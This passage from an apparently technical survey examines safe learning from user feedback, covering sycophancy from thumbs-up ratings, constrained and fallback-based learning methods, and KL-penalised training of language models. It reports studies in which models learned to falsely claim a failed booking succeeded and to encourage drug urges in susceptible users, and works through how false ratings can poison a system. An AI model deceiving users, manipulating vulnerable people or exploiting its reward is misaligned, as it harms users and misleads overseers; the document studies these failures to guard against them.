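The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits the strength of disapproval in the 2011 data. But ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

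OpenAI's tests with a small number of users did not reveal the new model's sycophancy. Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use suggested that people liked the model. Because the company used ratings for both training and testing, an answer that wrongly pleased users could do well in both. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

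It isn't clear how much of the change the ratings caused, because the update also included newer data and changes to memory, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users come to regret, but not with harm they never notice or never connect with the advice.

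Some people like sycophantic replies even after recognising the sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the user discussions it analysed, and a loss of trust in about 1.3%. People who join such discussions may not be typical users, but their comments show that even an informed user's approval can't establish that a reply was accurate or good for that user.

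Meta had a related failure with the twelfth version of its chat model. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred the new version's replies in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement fell when real users tried it. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference above 65% as a warning that the chat model has learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They also found that user signals stayed noisy after extensive filtering, so they used trained annotators' judgements as the main reward. The warning protects engagement, but people can spend more time with a system that is bad for them.

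### Learning to please susceptible users

A reply that most users would reject can still earn approval from a few. To test whether a language model would learn to exploit this, Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

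In another task, simulated users talked to a model acting as a therapist about urges such as returning to drugs. When only 2% of the users rewarded the model for encouraging these urges, it learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised the susceptible users from their descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. After this training, the model scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

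Williams and colleagues tried using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model began talking users out of booking instead. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy task, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

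The study had no real users, and the researchers chose tasks in which they expected trouble, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. They used a standard training method without a posterior over user errors. But they attribute the result to the feedback rather than the method, and a Bayesian learner with the wrong likelihood would also be vulnerable.

Suppose a Bayesian system starts with a 99% probability that encouraging a certain type of user is harmful. It assumes that users approve 90% of helpful replies and 10% of harmful ones, so each approval multiplies the odds that encouragement is helpful by nine. After four approvals, the system puts the probability that encouragement is helpful at 98.5%. But if these users approve harmful replies as often as helpful ones, their approvals are no evidence either way, and the probability that encouragement is harmful should still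 be 99%.

A Bayesian model can represent this kind of bias if the designers know about it, but the system may be unable to discover it from feedback alone. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among several options. An option works with probability μ. The user sees a success as a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v, so the option appears to work with probability

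ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With the rates from the opening example, an option that works half the time appears to work 75.5% of the time. The biased user therefore makes the same pattern of choices as an accurate user whose option does work 75.5% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two users made them. A system that receives only the overall approval rate has the same problem, because good replies and lenient users can produce the same rate.

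An observer can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results because they expect good ones, by deliberately making the user's chosen option fail several times. A user who judges the results accurately gives the option up, while a sufficiently biased user keeps choosing it. The test can fail if the user's bias does not depend on what they expect. In a live service, it would also harm the users it was meant to protect by exposing them to deliberate failures.

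Independently checking the results is a safer source of information. Suppose experts examine 200 dialogues from the opening example and find 100 failures, of which users approved 57. The estimate of f is then 0.57, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected success rate a standard deviation of almost 7 points, and collecting more user ratings cannot reduce it.

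However, the experts already measured the success rate directly, to within about 3.5 points, when they counted the failures. Correcting the ratings is worthwhile only if the same error rates apply to replies that nobody has checked. They may not, because in the 2011 figures f varied from 26% to 68% between policies that served the same kind of callers.

### Deliberately false ratings

Williams and colleagues include deliberate poisoning among the causes of bad feedback. Some users may want a system to behave harmfully and choose their ratings to make it do so. A model that treats errors as random and independent offers little protection, because an attacker can submit many false ratings that agree.

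Suppose a reply fails 90% of the time and has 20 honest ratings, two of them approvals. With a prior worth one success and one failure, its estimated success rate is 14%. An attacker then adds 60 approvals, which raises the estimate to 77%. If the alternative is a reply known to work 60% of the time, the system switches to the bad one. Even if the attacker stops and everyone else rates honestly, about 28 more people will receive the bad reply before its estimate falls below 60%.

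An attack on a good new reply can take fewer false ratings and last longer. With the same prior and no honest ratings yet, ten false disapprovals lower the reply's estimated success rate from 50% to 8%. A system that chooses by expected success will then not use the reply, so it will get no honest ratings to correct the estimate.

A Bayesian model can account for an attack if designers can limit the number of false ratings. Suppose a reply has 62 approvals among 80 ratings. If at most five ratings are false, the approval rate among honest users is between 76% and 83%. If as many as 60 could be false, that rate is between 10% and 100%, and the ratings are almost useless.

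Designers therefore have to control who can submit ratings. For example, they can accept only one rating per customer, and only after a genuine transaction. Preventing manipulation is harder when a system tailors its replies to small groups, because each group supplies few honest ratings for an attacker to outweigh. Williams and colleagues warn that users could train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with a particular profile. The overall approval rate would barely change, so designers would have to check the replies given to each group against evidence from outside the group.

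## Constraints, fallback policies and asking for help

Checking ratings against outside evidence takes time, and meanwhile the system has to answer people using an uncertain posterior. Designers can plan for this by having the system hand the turn to a fallback policy, a cautious policy they already trust, or ask a person a question. They can also set a constraint on expected harm and block any action that would violate it. Designers can use the posterior to help decide when the system should hold back, but they have to supply the safe alternative themselves.

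### A rule-based teacher

*Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gave a learning dialogue system a teacher made of three hand-written rules. Under these rules, the system confirms a preference it is only moderately sure of, offers a restaurant once it has at least one usable preference, and otherwise asks for another. The rules alone succeeded in 69.5% of dialogues with simulated callers looking for restaurants in Cambridge.

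The learner was a neural network that estimated the value of each action. To measure its certainty, the researchers used dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units (here 20%) on each run. They ran the network 32 times at every turn, and each run counted as one vote for the action with the highest estimated value. The learner's certainty was the winning action's share of the votes. Dropout roughly approximates Bayesian inference, so the 32 runs resemble 32 draws from a posterior.

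The teaching followed these steps.

1. The learner proposes the action with the most votes.
2. With probability p, the system carries out the teacher's action instead.
3. The learner's reward rises by 0.05 if the action matches the teacher's choice and falls by 0.05 if it does not.
4. As the learner's average certainty over recent dialogues approaches a threshold, p falls.
5. When that average has stayed above the threshold for a set number of dialogues, the teaching ends for good.

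Safety was measured by adding up how far the success rate fell short of the teacher's 69.5% over 10,000 training dialogues. A total of 100 means roughly 100 more failed dialogues than the rules would have produced. The table gives averages over 40 runs.

| Learner | Shortfall during training | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no teacher | 1,043 | 68.4% |
| Network with dropout, one run per turn, no teacher | 321 | 70.9% |
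| Network with 32 votes, no teacher | 258 | 74.9% |
| Different learner, pre-trained on 500 of the teacher's dialogues | 177 | 72.6% |
| 32 votes, teacher guides the first 500 dialogues | 49 | 75.1% |
| 32 votes, teacher withdraws as certainty rises | 19 | 75.1% |

Dropout removed more than two thirds of the ordinary network's shortfall even with a single run per turn. Voting lowered the shortfall further, from 321 to 258, and 500 dialogues with a teacher removed most of the rest. The full method, which also used the extra reward and kept the teacher's examples in a separate memory, lowered it by about 30 more dialogues in 10,000. Despite its early caution, the learner ended up more than five percentage points better than its teacher.

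The rule-based teacher steps in at random turns, with a probability that depends on average certainty over recent dialogues, rather than at the turns where the votes of the 32 runs are split. Once the teaching has ended, a caller with an unusual request gets no help from the rules, even if the runs disagree completely.

Certainty about which action is best is also a poor measure of the risk of harm. Suppose a reply is worth 3 points with probability 98% and −100 points with probability 2%, while the alternative is worth 0.5. If the runs were true draws from the posterior, about 98% of the votes would go to the risky reply, with a 52% chance that all 32 would. But two harmless replies of equal value would split the votes evenly and make the learner look very unsure.

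The experiment also produced a safer way to use what a policy has learned, which is to turn it into a rule that designers can read before any live user encounters it. The researchers compared one trained policy with the existing rules over 5,000 simulated dialogues and looked for turns where the two chose different actions. The trained policy often asked which part of town the user wanted when the rules would already have offered a restaurant. Adding that question as a fourth rule raised the rules' success rate from 69.5% to 74.9%, and revising the confirmation rule as well raised it to 75.3%.

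### Asking when a mistake would be costly

A human teacher can handle cases that the rules do not cover, but people's time is expensive. *Affordable On-line Dialogue Policy Learning* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) compares ways to use a limited teaching budget. The system should save its questions for the decisions with the highest expected loss, which it can identify from a posterior.

Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, used the Bayes risk for this purpose. Like a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, their model treats the unknown parameters θ as hidden, but the system can ask questions about them as well as act. The Bayes risk of an action a in belief b is the loss to expect from taking it without knowing θ:

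risk(a) = Σ P(θ | D) [Q_θ(b, a\*_θ) − Q_θ(b, a)]

Here a\*_θ is the best action if θ were true. The system finds the action with the lowest risk and asks a question if that risk is greater than the penalty for asking.

If the risky new reply is bad, giving it loses 100.5 points compared with the known reply, so its risk is 0.02 × 100.5, or 2.01. If it is good, withholding it loses 2.5 points, so the known reply has a risk of 0.98 × 2.5, or 2.45. Suppose asking an expert deducts 1 point from the reward. The system should ask, because the correct answer raises the expected reward from 0.94 to 2.95, or to 1.95 after the deduction. A planner that could not ask would have given the new reply and accepted the 2% chance that it is bad.

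Asking a question takes a little of the user's time, whereas an experiment can expose the user to the harm itself. But asking only helps if the person asked knows the answer. It can settle whether a wheelchair's owner wants to go to the kitchen, but not whether the emergency number in a reply is out of date, because the caller doesn't know.

The rule also misses harms that seem unlikely enough. If the reply had a 0.2% chance of being bad, its risk would be 0.2 points and the system would not ask. That calculation counts only the present user, although an expert's answer about the number would apply to everyone. If 100 people would receive the reply before anyone noticed the harm, the expected loss would be about 20 points, and the question would be well worth asking.

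In the longer journal version of the same work, Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012) point out that asking people what the system should do also lets it learn the reward model without anyone specifying reward values. This helps because Bayes-adaptive planners usually take the reward as given. A person may find it easier to say "don't do that" than to choose between a penalty of 100 and one of 300.

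### Avoiding acts that make users hang up

When nobody is available to answer questions, designers can still have the system avoid actions they know are risky. Carrara and colleagues tried this with ε-safe, an algorithm that picks one of three policies at random before every action. One takes the action with the highest estimated value, one explores, and the third, the cautious policy, never asks callers to use the keypad. When the recogniser is less than 50% sure of an answer, the cautious policy asks the caller to repeat it aloud.

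The researchers expected this caution to keep callers on the line and so speed up learning. They simulated 1,000 dialogues with each of ten callers and repeated the experiment ten times. Each caller had a different probability of hanging up when asked to use the keypad.

Carrara and colleagues concluded that the cautious version kept callers in the dialogue but did not speed up learning. The evidence that it kept callers is indirect, because their curves do not show how many callers hung up during training. They also thought their model of hanging up was too simple.

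Using a cautious policy on randomly chosen turns gives weak protection. If the policy controls 80% of turns, a six-turn dialogue has a 74% chance of including at least one turn it does not control. A system that could recognise the dangerous turns would need the cautious policy less often and protect callers better.

### A budget for harm

SOOPER, the algorithm Wendl and colleagues developed for robots, looks for those dangerous moments. It sets a limit d on the expected cost of each episode. It also needs a fallback policy, which the researchers call a "policy prior" although it is not a probability distribution. Designers can train this policy in a simulator or on old records.

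1. *Find the plausible models.* The system predicts what each action will do and puts an error band around every prediction. A model of the environment is plausible if it has stayed within all the bands so far.
2. *Estimate the future cost pessimistically.* For a proposed action a in state s, the system estimates the cost of taking a now and leaving every later step to the fallback policy. It adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

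   Q̄(s, a) = E[Σ γᵏ (c_k + λσ_k)]

Here c_k is the cost k steps from now, σ_k is the uncertainty of the model's prediction at that step, and λ sets the size of the penalty.
3. The system takes the action if the cost so far plus γᵗQ̄(s, a) is less than the budget d. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.
4. The system learns from the episode. The new data usually narrow the error bands, so the penalties shrink and more actions pass the check.
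5. The learner improves its policy in episodes simulated by the model. A simulated episode ends when the fallback policy would take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback policy would earn from there.

Suppose the budget is 1.0 and the episode has already used 0.6. The system expects the proposed action and the fallback policy after it to use another 0.3, after discounting, and the penalty for uncertainty is 0.2. The total is 1.1, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback policy takes over. Without the penalty, the total would have been 0.9 and the action would have gone ahead. If later data reduce the penalty to 0.05, the total is 0.95 and the action is allowed.

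The check works because the system applies it before taking each action. If the previous action passed but the next one fails, the system hands control to the fallback policy, which could still finish the episode within the budget from the state the previous action was expected to lead to.

In step 5, a plan that triggers the cautious fallback policy gets only the reward that policy would get, so the learner looks for plans that do better without triggering it. The learner also receives a bonus for visiting situations that the model predicts poorly. Data from those situations can show that a policy that looked too dangerous is within the budget.

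### What the theorem needs and what the robots did

Wendl and colleagues prove that, if five conditions hold, the expected cost has a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying within the budget in every episode, including the first.

- The random part of each change of state is independent Gaussian noise with a fixed variance.
- Small changes in the state or the action lead to small changes in what happens, in the reward and in the cost, and the designers know how large these changes can be.
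- The true dynamics are no more complex than a limit that the designers also know.
- The fallback policy keeps within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and its cost is limited from every other state too.
- The true model stays inside the error bands throughout learning.

They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, provided that the amount left to learn grows slowly enough.

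The experiments used neural networks instead of the kind of model that the theorem describes, and measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks, so the results test the method without the full guarantee. On five simulated control tasks, the fallback policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER kept the measured cost within the budget on all five, and no other method that also did so was clearly better. It also stayed within the budget when it started from a policy trained on 2 million recorded steps, and when it controlled a pole from small greyscale images.

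The researchers then let SOOPER learn on a real remote-controlled car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. By the end of training it earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget after every update. They ran the experiment five times with different random numbers, which is better evidence than the single learning runs of the live dialogue trials, but too few runs to show that rare failures are rare enough.

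The guarantee limits only expected cost. A reply with a 1% chance of a harm assigned a cost of 40 adds 0.4 to the estimated cost, so it can still pass the check when the budget is 1.0. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on the probability of entering particular states to future work.

### Could a dialogue meet these conditions?

A fallback policy is the easiest condition for a dialogue system to meet. France Telecom's service already passed difficult calls to human operators. Other systems can fall back on giving only answers that staff have checked. But the policy has to be safe to switch to at any point in the conversation, and declining to answer is not safe for a caller who describes a medical emergency. A transfer to an operator isn't safe either if the caller has to wait twenty minutes.

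The smoothness condition is much harder to meet in dialogue. Two cars that start from nearly the same position and steer by nearly the same amount end up close together, but "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by one word and can have very different consequences. Designers would need a way to describe replies so that similar descriptions always mean similar consequences, and they would need to know how much the consequences can differ. Gaussian noise is also a poor model of a caller who either stays on the line or hangs up.

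Even where its conditions hold, the theorem can require very certain predictions. The required penalty λ grows with γ/(1 − γ) and with the square root of the number of features in the state. For a system with 129 features, like the one in the 2013 live trial, λ is about 1,200 when γ is 0.99 and the remaining factors are 1. A total prediction uncertainty of 0.001 then adds 1.2 to the cost of a single turn, so with a budget of 1.0 the fallback policy would handle every call.

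SOOPER also needs a measure of the harm done so far in an episode. A collision with a tyre is easy to detect, but a caller who is given the wrong opening hours may thank the system, and the harm goes unnoticed. In the example above, if 0.4 of the 0.6 already accumulated came from unnoticed harm, the system would calculate a total of 0.7 and carry on.

A change in the users creates a different problem, because the set of plausible models can only shrink. A model has to fit all the earlier error bands as well as the latest one, so if a recogniser gets worse after a year, earlier data may already have excluded the model that now describes it. The system would then need to discard old bands, which the theorem does not cover.

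In a small system, designers can still use the budget check without the theorem. Suppose asking callers to use the keypad makes an estimated 6% of them hang up, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The budget is 0.1 hang-ups per dialogue. For safety, the designers add two standard deviations to the estimate, which raises it to 0.12, over the budget. The system therefore never uses the keypad and never gets the data that could narrow the estimate. It also can't learn from a slightly milder version of the keypad request, as a car can learn about a tight curve from a slightly wider one.

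One solution is to check a whole policy instead of each action. A policy that offers the keypad to a random half of callers has a pessimistic estimate of 0.06 for the hang-up rate, so it passes. If 6% of the callers offered the keypad actually hang up, about 160 dialogues with roughly five hang-ups bring the pessimistic estimate for the keypad down to 0.10. The policy's average is lower because it includes the other half of callers, who face no risk, but callers offered the keypad in the meantime still face the full risk.

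Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, checked whole policies in this way for machines, such as a car crossing a junction without hitting another. Their Gaussian process predicts a distribution over states at each step, and they multiply together the probabilities that the state is safe at each step. With ten steps that are each 99% safe, the product is about 90%. If the product is below the required level, the algorithm does not run the policy and searches again with more weight on safety. An unsafe policy can still pass this check if the model is wrong.

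### When every trial version must be safe

A language model has too many possible replies for designers to keep an error band for each. ZO-LBPG, the algorithm that Chen, Huang and colleagues propose, therefore uses people's judgements of the replies to adjust the policy's parameters in small steps, rather than predicting what individual replies will do.

The algorithm finds out which way to adjust the parameters by changing them slightly in a random direction and generating a reply to a prompt. It also generates a second reply with the original parameters and the same random numbers, so that any difference comes from the change. Evaluators say which reply is more helpful and which is less harmful. These judgements, averaged over many pairs and directions, show how helpfulness and harmlessness vary with the parameters. Evaluators also judge whether single replies are acceptable.

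The constraint says that average harmlessness must stay above a threshold, and the distance above it is the margin. Two devices keep the margin positive. The first is a barrier, which changes the objective to

helpfulness + η log(margin)

for a single constraint. The weight on improving the margin is η divided by the margin. At η = 0.05, that weight is 0.1 when the margin is 0.5, but 5 when the margin is 0.01, so the constraint dominates as the policy gets close to it. The second device limits the size of each step so that no update can use up more than half of the margin. Both use a low estimate of the margin, to allow for errors in the judgements.

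The safety theorem covers both the main policy and its slightly altered versions. It assumes that the starting policy has a known positive margin and that the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. There must also always be a way to adjust the parameters that improves every constraint close to its threshold. The designers must know how the evaluators' answers depend on the true quality of a reply.

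That last condition raises the problem of biased feedback again. Under the usual formula, 38% of evaluators should accept a reply that falls 0.5 below the threshold. If lenient evaluators accept it 55% of the time, the algorithm estimates that the reply is 0.2 above the threshold.

### The language-model test

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. They kept the model fixed and trained only eight added parameters. Two other language models scored each reply for helpfulness and harm, and the researchers turned these scores into noisy answers from 256 simulated evaluators per question, with no human participants. The comparison method in the table, ZPGPD-HF, corrects violations after they occur and is designed to satisfy the constraint on average.

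| Method | Versions below the threshold | Lowest estimated margin | Helpfulness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| No constraint | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness by 0.35 from a starting score of 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 5, while every version of the main policy had a positive estimated margin. The rival's lead is partly due to its unsafe versions. Its helpfulness was 2.86 when counting only versions above the threshold. The unconstrained method reduced the margin to about −0.9 within 60 updates.

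The lowest estimated margin was +0.025, but each estimate had a standard error of about 0.05, so a few versions may have been slightly below the threshold. However, the lowest of several hundred noisy estimates is likely to be too low, and the margin usually stayed near 0.17.

The theorem gives no guarantee for this run. It holds with probability 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ is the error allowed at each. With 300 updates and δ = 0.1, this equals −29. A 95% guarantee would require δ to be about 0.00017, and therefore more judgements.

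The algorithm already used about 157 million simulated judgements over the run, since each update required 1,024 × 256 judgements of single replies and 2 × 512 × 256 comparisons. In the theory, one part of the requirement grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so doubling them from 8 to 16 multiplies that part by 32.

The confidence bounds in ZO-LBPG come from the observed frequencies. They are not Bayesian and have no prior over how harmful a reply might be. Prior knowledge enters through the starting policy and, in this test, also through the choice of the eight parameters, which the researchers derived from pairs of safe and unsafe replies and pairs of more and less helpful ones. When they had chosen the parameters without such data, changing their values altered almost every reply but hardly affected helpfulness or harmlessness.

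Caution reduced reward more in a separate test on a small artificial problem with six states and three constraints. ZO-LBPG never broke a constraint, but its reward fell 11% short of the best permitted reward with accurate feedback and 18% short with noisy feedback. The rival method fell only 2% and 3% short, but about two thirds of its versions broke a constraint during learning.

### New actions in a few checked stages

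Many companies cannot update a policy after every conversation, and may not want to. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) propose DEPSUE, a framework for releasing a small number of policies one after another and checking each against recorded data before its release.

The check uses data from the old policy π₀ to estimate how well a new policy π would have performed. It multiplies each recorded reward by π(a | x) / π₀(a | x), the new policy's probability of taking that action in that situation divided by the old policy's, and caps very large ratios. It then subtracts an allowance for chance. The new policy passes if the result is above a safety threshold C, such as 95% of the old policy's reward.

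The records contain no rewards for actions that the old policy never took, so the estimate gives those actions a reward of zero. If a new policy gives new replies to 10% of users and otherwise copies the old one, its estimated reward is at most 90% of the old policy's, and it fails the check. Assuming zero is safe only if zero is the worst possible reward, as it is in the researchers' model. In a dialogue system where a reply can have a reward of −100, designers would have to assume −100 for every unknown reply, and hardly any new policies would pass.

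DEPSUE relaxes the check by carrying forward what earlier stages earned above the threshold. At stage k, it requires

low estimate for the new policy + rewards of the earlier stages > k × C

Suppose the old policy earns 1.00 per user, C is 0.95 and the first stage earns 1.05. The second stage then has to earn only 0.85 (2 × 0.95 − 1.05), which leaves more room for new actions. But people in the second stage may then get service below the threshold because people in the first got service above it.

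Kiyohara and colleagues tested the framework on a recommendation task built from a collection of documents and labels, with 8,000 known actions and 2,000 new ones. A suitable action succeeded 80% of the time and an unsuitable one 20%, so no mistake was very harmful. They ran each method 30 times, and rewards in the table are relative to the old policy.

| Method | Reward and share of new actions, poor old policy | Reward and share of new actions, near-optimal old policy | Runs below the threshold, near-optimal old policy |
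|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning from records | 0.84, 17% | 0.56, 13% | 30 |
| Old policy, with a random new action 5% of the time | 0.99, 5% | 0.98, 5% | 0 |
| DEPSUE, one stage | 1.09, 9% | 1.04, 1% | 0 |
| DEPSUE, five stages | 1.03, 11% | 0.97, 2% | 2 |

When the old policy was poor, DEPSUE tried more new actions than the simple 5% rule and still earned more. When the old policy was near-optimal, the simple rule tried more new actions than the five-stage version, earned slightly more and never fell below the threshold. A company that already has a good dialogue system and mainly wants to try new replies may therefore gain little from the more complicated method.

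Stages do let staff read a sample of conversations before the next release and look for harms that the reward leaves out, a practical advantage that the experiment did not measure. But a bad policy stays in use until its stage ends, unless someone stops it early. If a stage covers 2,000 dialogues and gives a new reply in 5% of them, about 100 people receive that reply before the next check.

### What designers must know in advance

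| Method | Needed before the first user | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based teacher | Rules that already give acceptable service | No formal limit |
| Questions based on expected loss | A prior that includes the danger, a cost for each question, a person who knows the answer | Expected loss from one decision |
| ε-safe | A cautious policy and a list of risky acts | No formal limit |
| SOOPER | A fallback policy that is safe from every state, known limits on how the environment behaves, a measure of cost | Expected cost of every episode |
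| ZO-LBPG | A starting policy within all limits, evaluators whose errors are understood | Average harm from every version of the policy |
| DEPSUE | Records from an acceptable policy, with the probability of each action | Shortfall in average reward up to each stage |

Designers of a telephone service can often supply what the less demanding methods need, because they have existing rules and human operators. The strongest guarantees require knowledge that is much harder to obtain. Nobody can currently say how fast the consequences of a reply change with its wording, and evaluators' error rates can differ from one policy to the next.

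An overconfident posterior weakens several of these protections at once. The teacher withdraws too early, the system asks too few questions, and the penalty for uncertainty in the budget check is too small. Designers can reduce this weakness with limits that do not depend on the posterior. Chen, Zhou and colleagues describe a 2008 method by Jason Williams in which business rules list the permitted actions and the learner chooses only among those. If the list excludes unchecked advice on medicine doses, even a very confident learner cannot give it, but the list covers only the dangers that its designers thought of.

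The fallback needs the most capacity just after release, when the posterior is widest. As France Telecom's system learned, the share of calls it passed to operators fell by almost half. A company that hired only enough operators for the trained system would have had too few in the first days, and callers who needed the fallback would have had to wait.

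## Language models that learn from their users

Callers to France Telecom's service heard only sentences that developers had written in advance. A large language model composes its own replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can therefore give replies that nobody has checked, and there are too many possible replies to keep pseudo-counts for each. Developers who train such models on conversations still use the word "prior", but they mean several different things by it.

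### Three meanings of "prior"

Suppose a telephone company's assistant can advise a caller with a dead line to restart the router. A prior, as the term has been used so far, is a distribution over how often this advice works, and its pseudo-counts determine how quickly failures should lower the estimated success rate.

Developers also use the word "prior" for the reference model, the pretrained language model from which further training starts. If this model gives the router advice in 40% of such conversations, that figure doesn't measure whether the advice works. The model may have learned the advice from support forums where it seldom helped anyone. The 40% also comes without pseudo-counts, so it doesn't determine how many failures should be enough to drop the advice.

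Pretraining also gives a model implicit knowledge about people. From a message such as "my nan's phone has gone dead", it may infer that the user is helping an elderly relative and needs simple steps. Like a good prior over parameters, this knowledge can spare users many questions and mistakes. But nobody wrote it down as probabilities, so designers can't adjust its weight, and they have to test the model's replies to find out which users the model misjudges.

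### The penalty for leaving the reference model

When developers train a language model on rewards, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The training then tries to

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives reply y, π(y) is the probability under the new policy, and r(y) is the reward. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy from the reference model. It is zero if the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

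π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the divergence from π\*. It reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the likelihood and π\* as the posterior.

This posterior is a distribution over replies. It does not represent uncertainty about what users need or whether the reward is right. The same reward estimate affects the posterior equally whether it comes from ten ratings or ten million, unless designers change β.

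The penalty makes unusual replies less likely without forbidding them. Suppose the reference model gives a certain reply once in a million times, and that reply earns 10 points more reward than any other.

| β | Probability under the best policy | Users who receive it, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 216 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 9,979 |

If the reward is accurate, the learner has found an excellent reply that the reference model almost never gives. But the reply may score well only because it flatters people, a problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, and the same formula then spreads the mistake to many users.

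At β = 1 the divergence is only 0.19 nats, so a developer who watches that figure may not notice the change. Designers could replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, but the limit would have to be very small. A limit of 0.1 nats per reply still lets a one-in-a-million reply reach a probability of 1.2%. Keeping that reply's probability to 1 in 10,000 requires a limit of about 0.0004 nats. Under that limit, a good reply that the reference model gives half the time could rise only to about 51%.

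The choice of reference model also matters, especially for a company that releases new versions often. Suppose one reply's reward is only 2 points higher than every other reply's, and β is 1. With a fixed reference model, the reply's probability rises from 1 in a million to about 7 in a million and stays there. If each release becomes the reference model for the next, the company is, in Bayesian terms, counting the same evidence again with every release. The reply's odds grow by the same factor each time, and its probability reaches 2.2% after five releases.

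### Learning from recorded chats

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that combined this penalty with an estimate of uncertainty so that it could learn without experimenting on live users. The researchers collected conversations between people and more than 40 dialogue models over several months. They derived rewards from signals such as how positive people's messages sounded, how long they stayed and how much they typed. Training on these recordings let them test a policy before anyone talked to it.

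Learning only from recordings also makes overestimates hard to correct. The system chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, and Q-learning relies on the highest estimated value among them. If every word is really worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 4. A system that could explore would try the overrated word and correct the estimate, but one that learns only from recordings keeps the error and uses the inflated estimate to calculate others.

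Jaques and colleagues used the divergence penalty to keep the system's replies close to those of a pretrained model, and so to replies likely to occur in the recordings. They also ran the network several times with dropout and used the lowest value each word received. Suppose three runs give a common word values of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.1, and a rare word values of 2, 6 and 9. The rare word has the higher average (5.7 compared with 5.0), but its lowest value is 2, so the system ranks the common word higher.

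The researchers then let people talk to the trained systems and reported significant improvements over earlier methods of learning from recordings. The rewards limit what this result can show about safety, because someone arguing with a bad reply may also type a lot and stay for a long time. To make the recordings, people also had to put up with whatever the original 40 models said.

### A reference model that only imitates

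Designers usually trust a reference model because it imitates people they trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the model does not guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose a company's staff never tell callers to open the junction box. A model trained on their records has too little data to rule out this advice, so it gives it once in 1,000 times. A policy that copies the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the staff.

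Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable theory of how the staff behave and gives simpler theories more prior probability. Each theory has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then predicts that the staff will do whatever maximises the learner's reward. Both fit the records from before the event equally well, so if describing the variant takes 20 extra bits, its probability stays at about a millionth of the original's.

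A learner can exploit that millionth by waiting for the event and then switching to the behaviour that the variant predicts. It incurs a single penalty of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent stayed cautious because of a similar altered copy of the world. Here the altered copies weaken the protection, because the imitator averages over its theories instead of planning for the worst of them.

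More training data helps very little. The theorem's upper bound depends on how simply one can describe the new event, not on how safely the staff behaved or how many records they left. As records accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and a copy of Mixtral with no further training played the student. The teacher's reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats.

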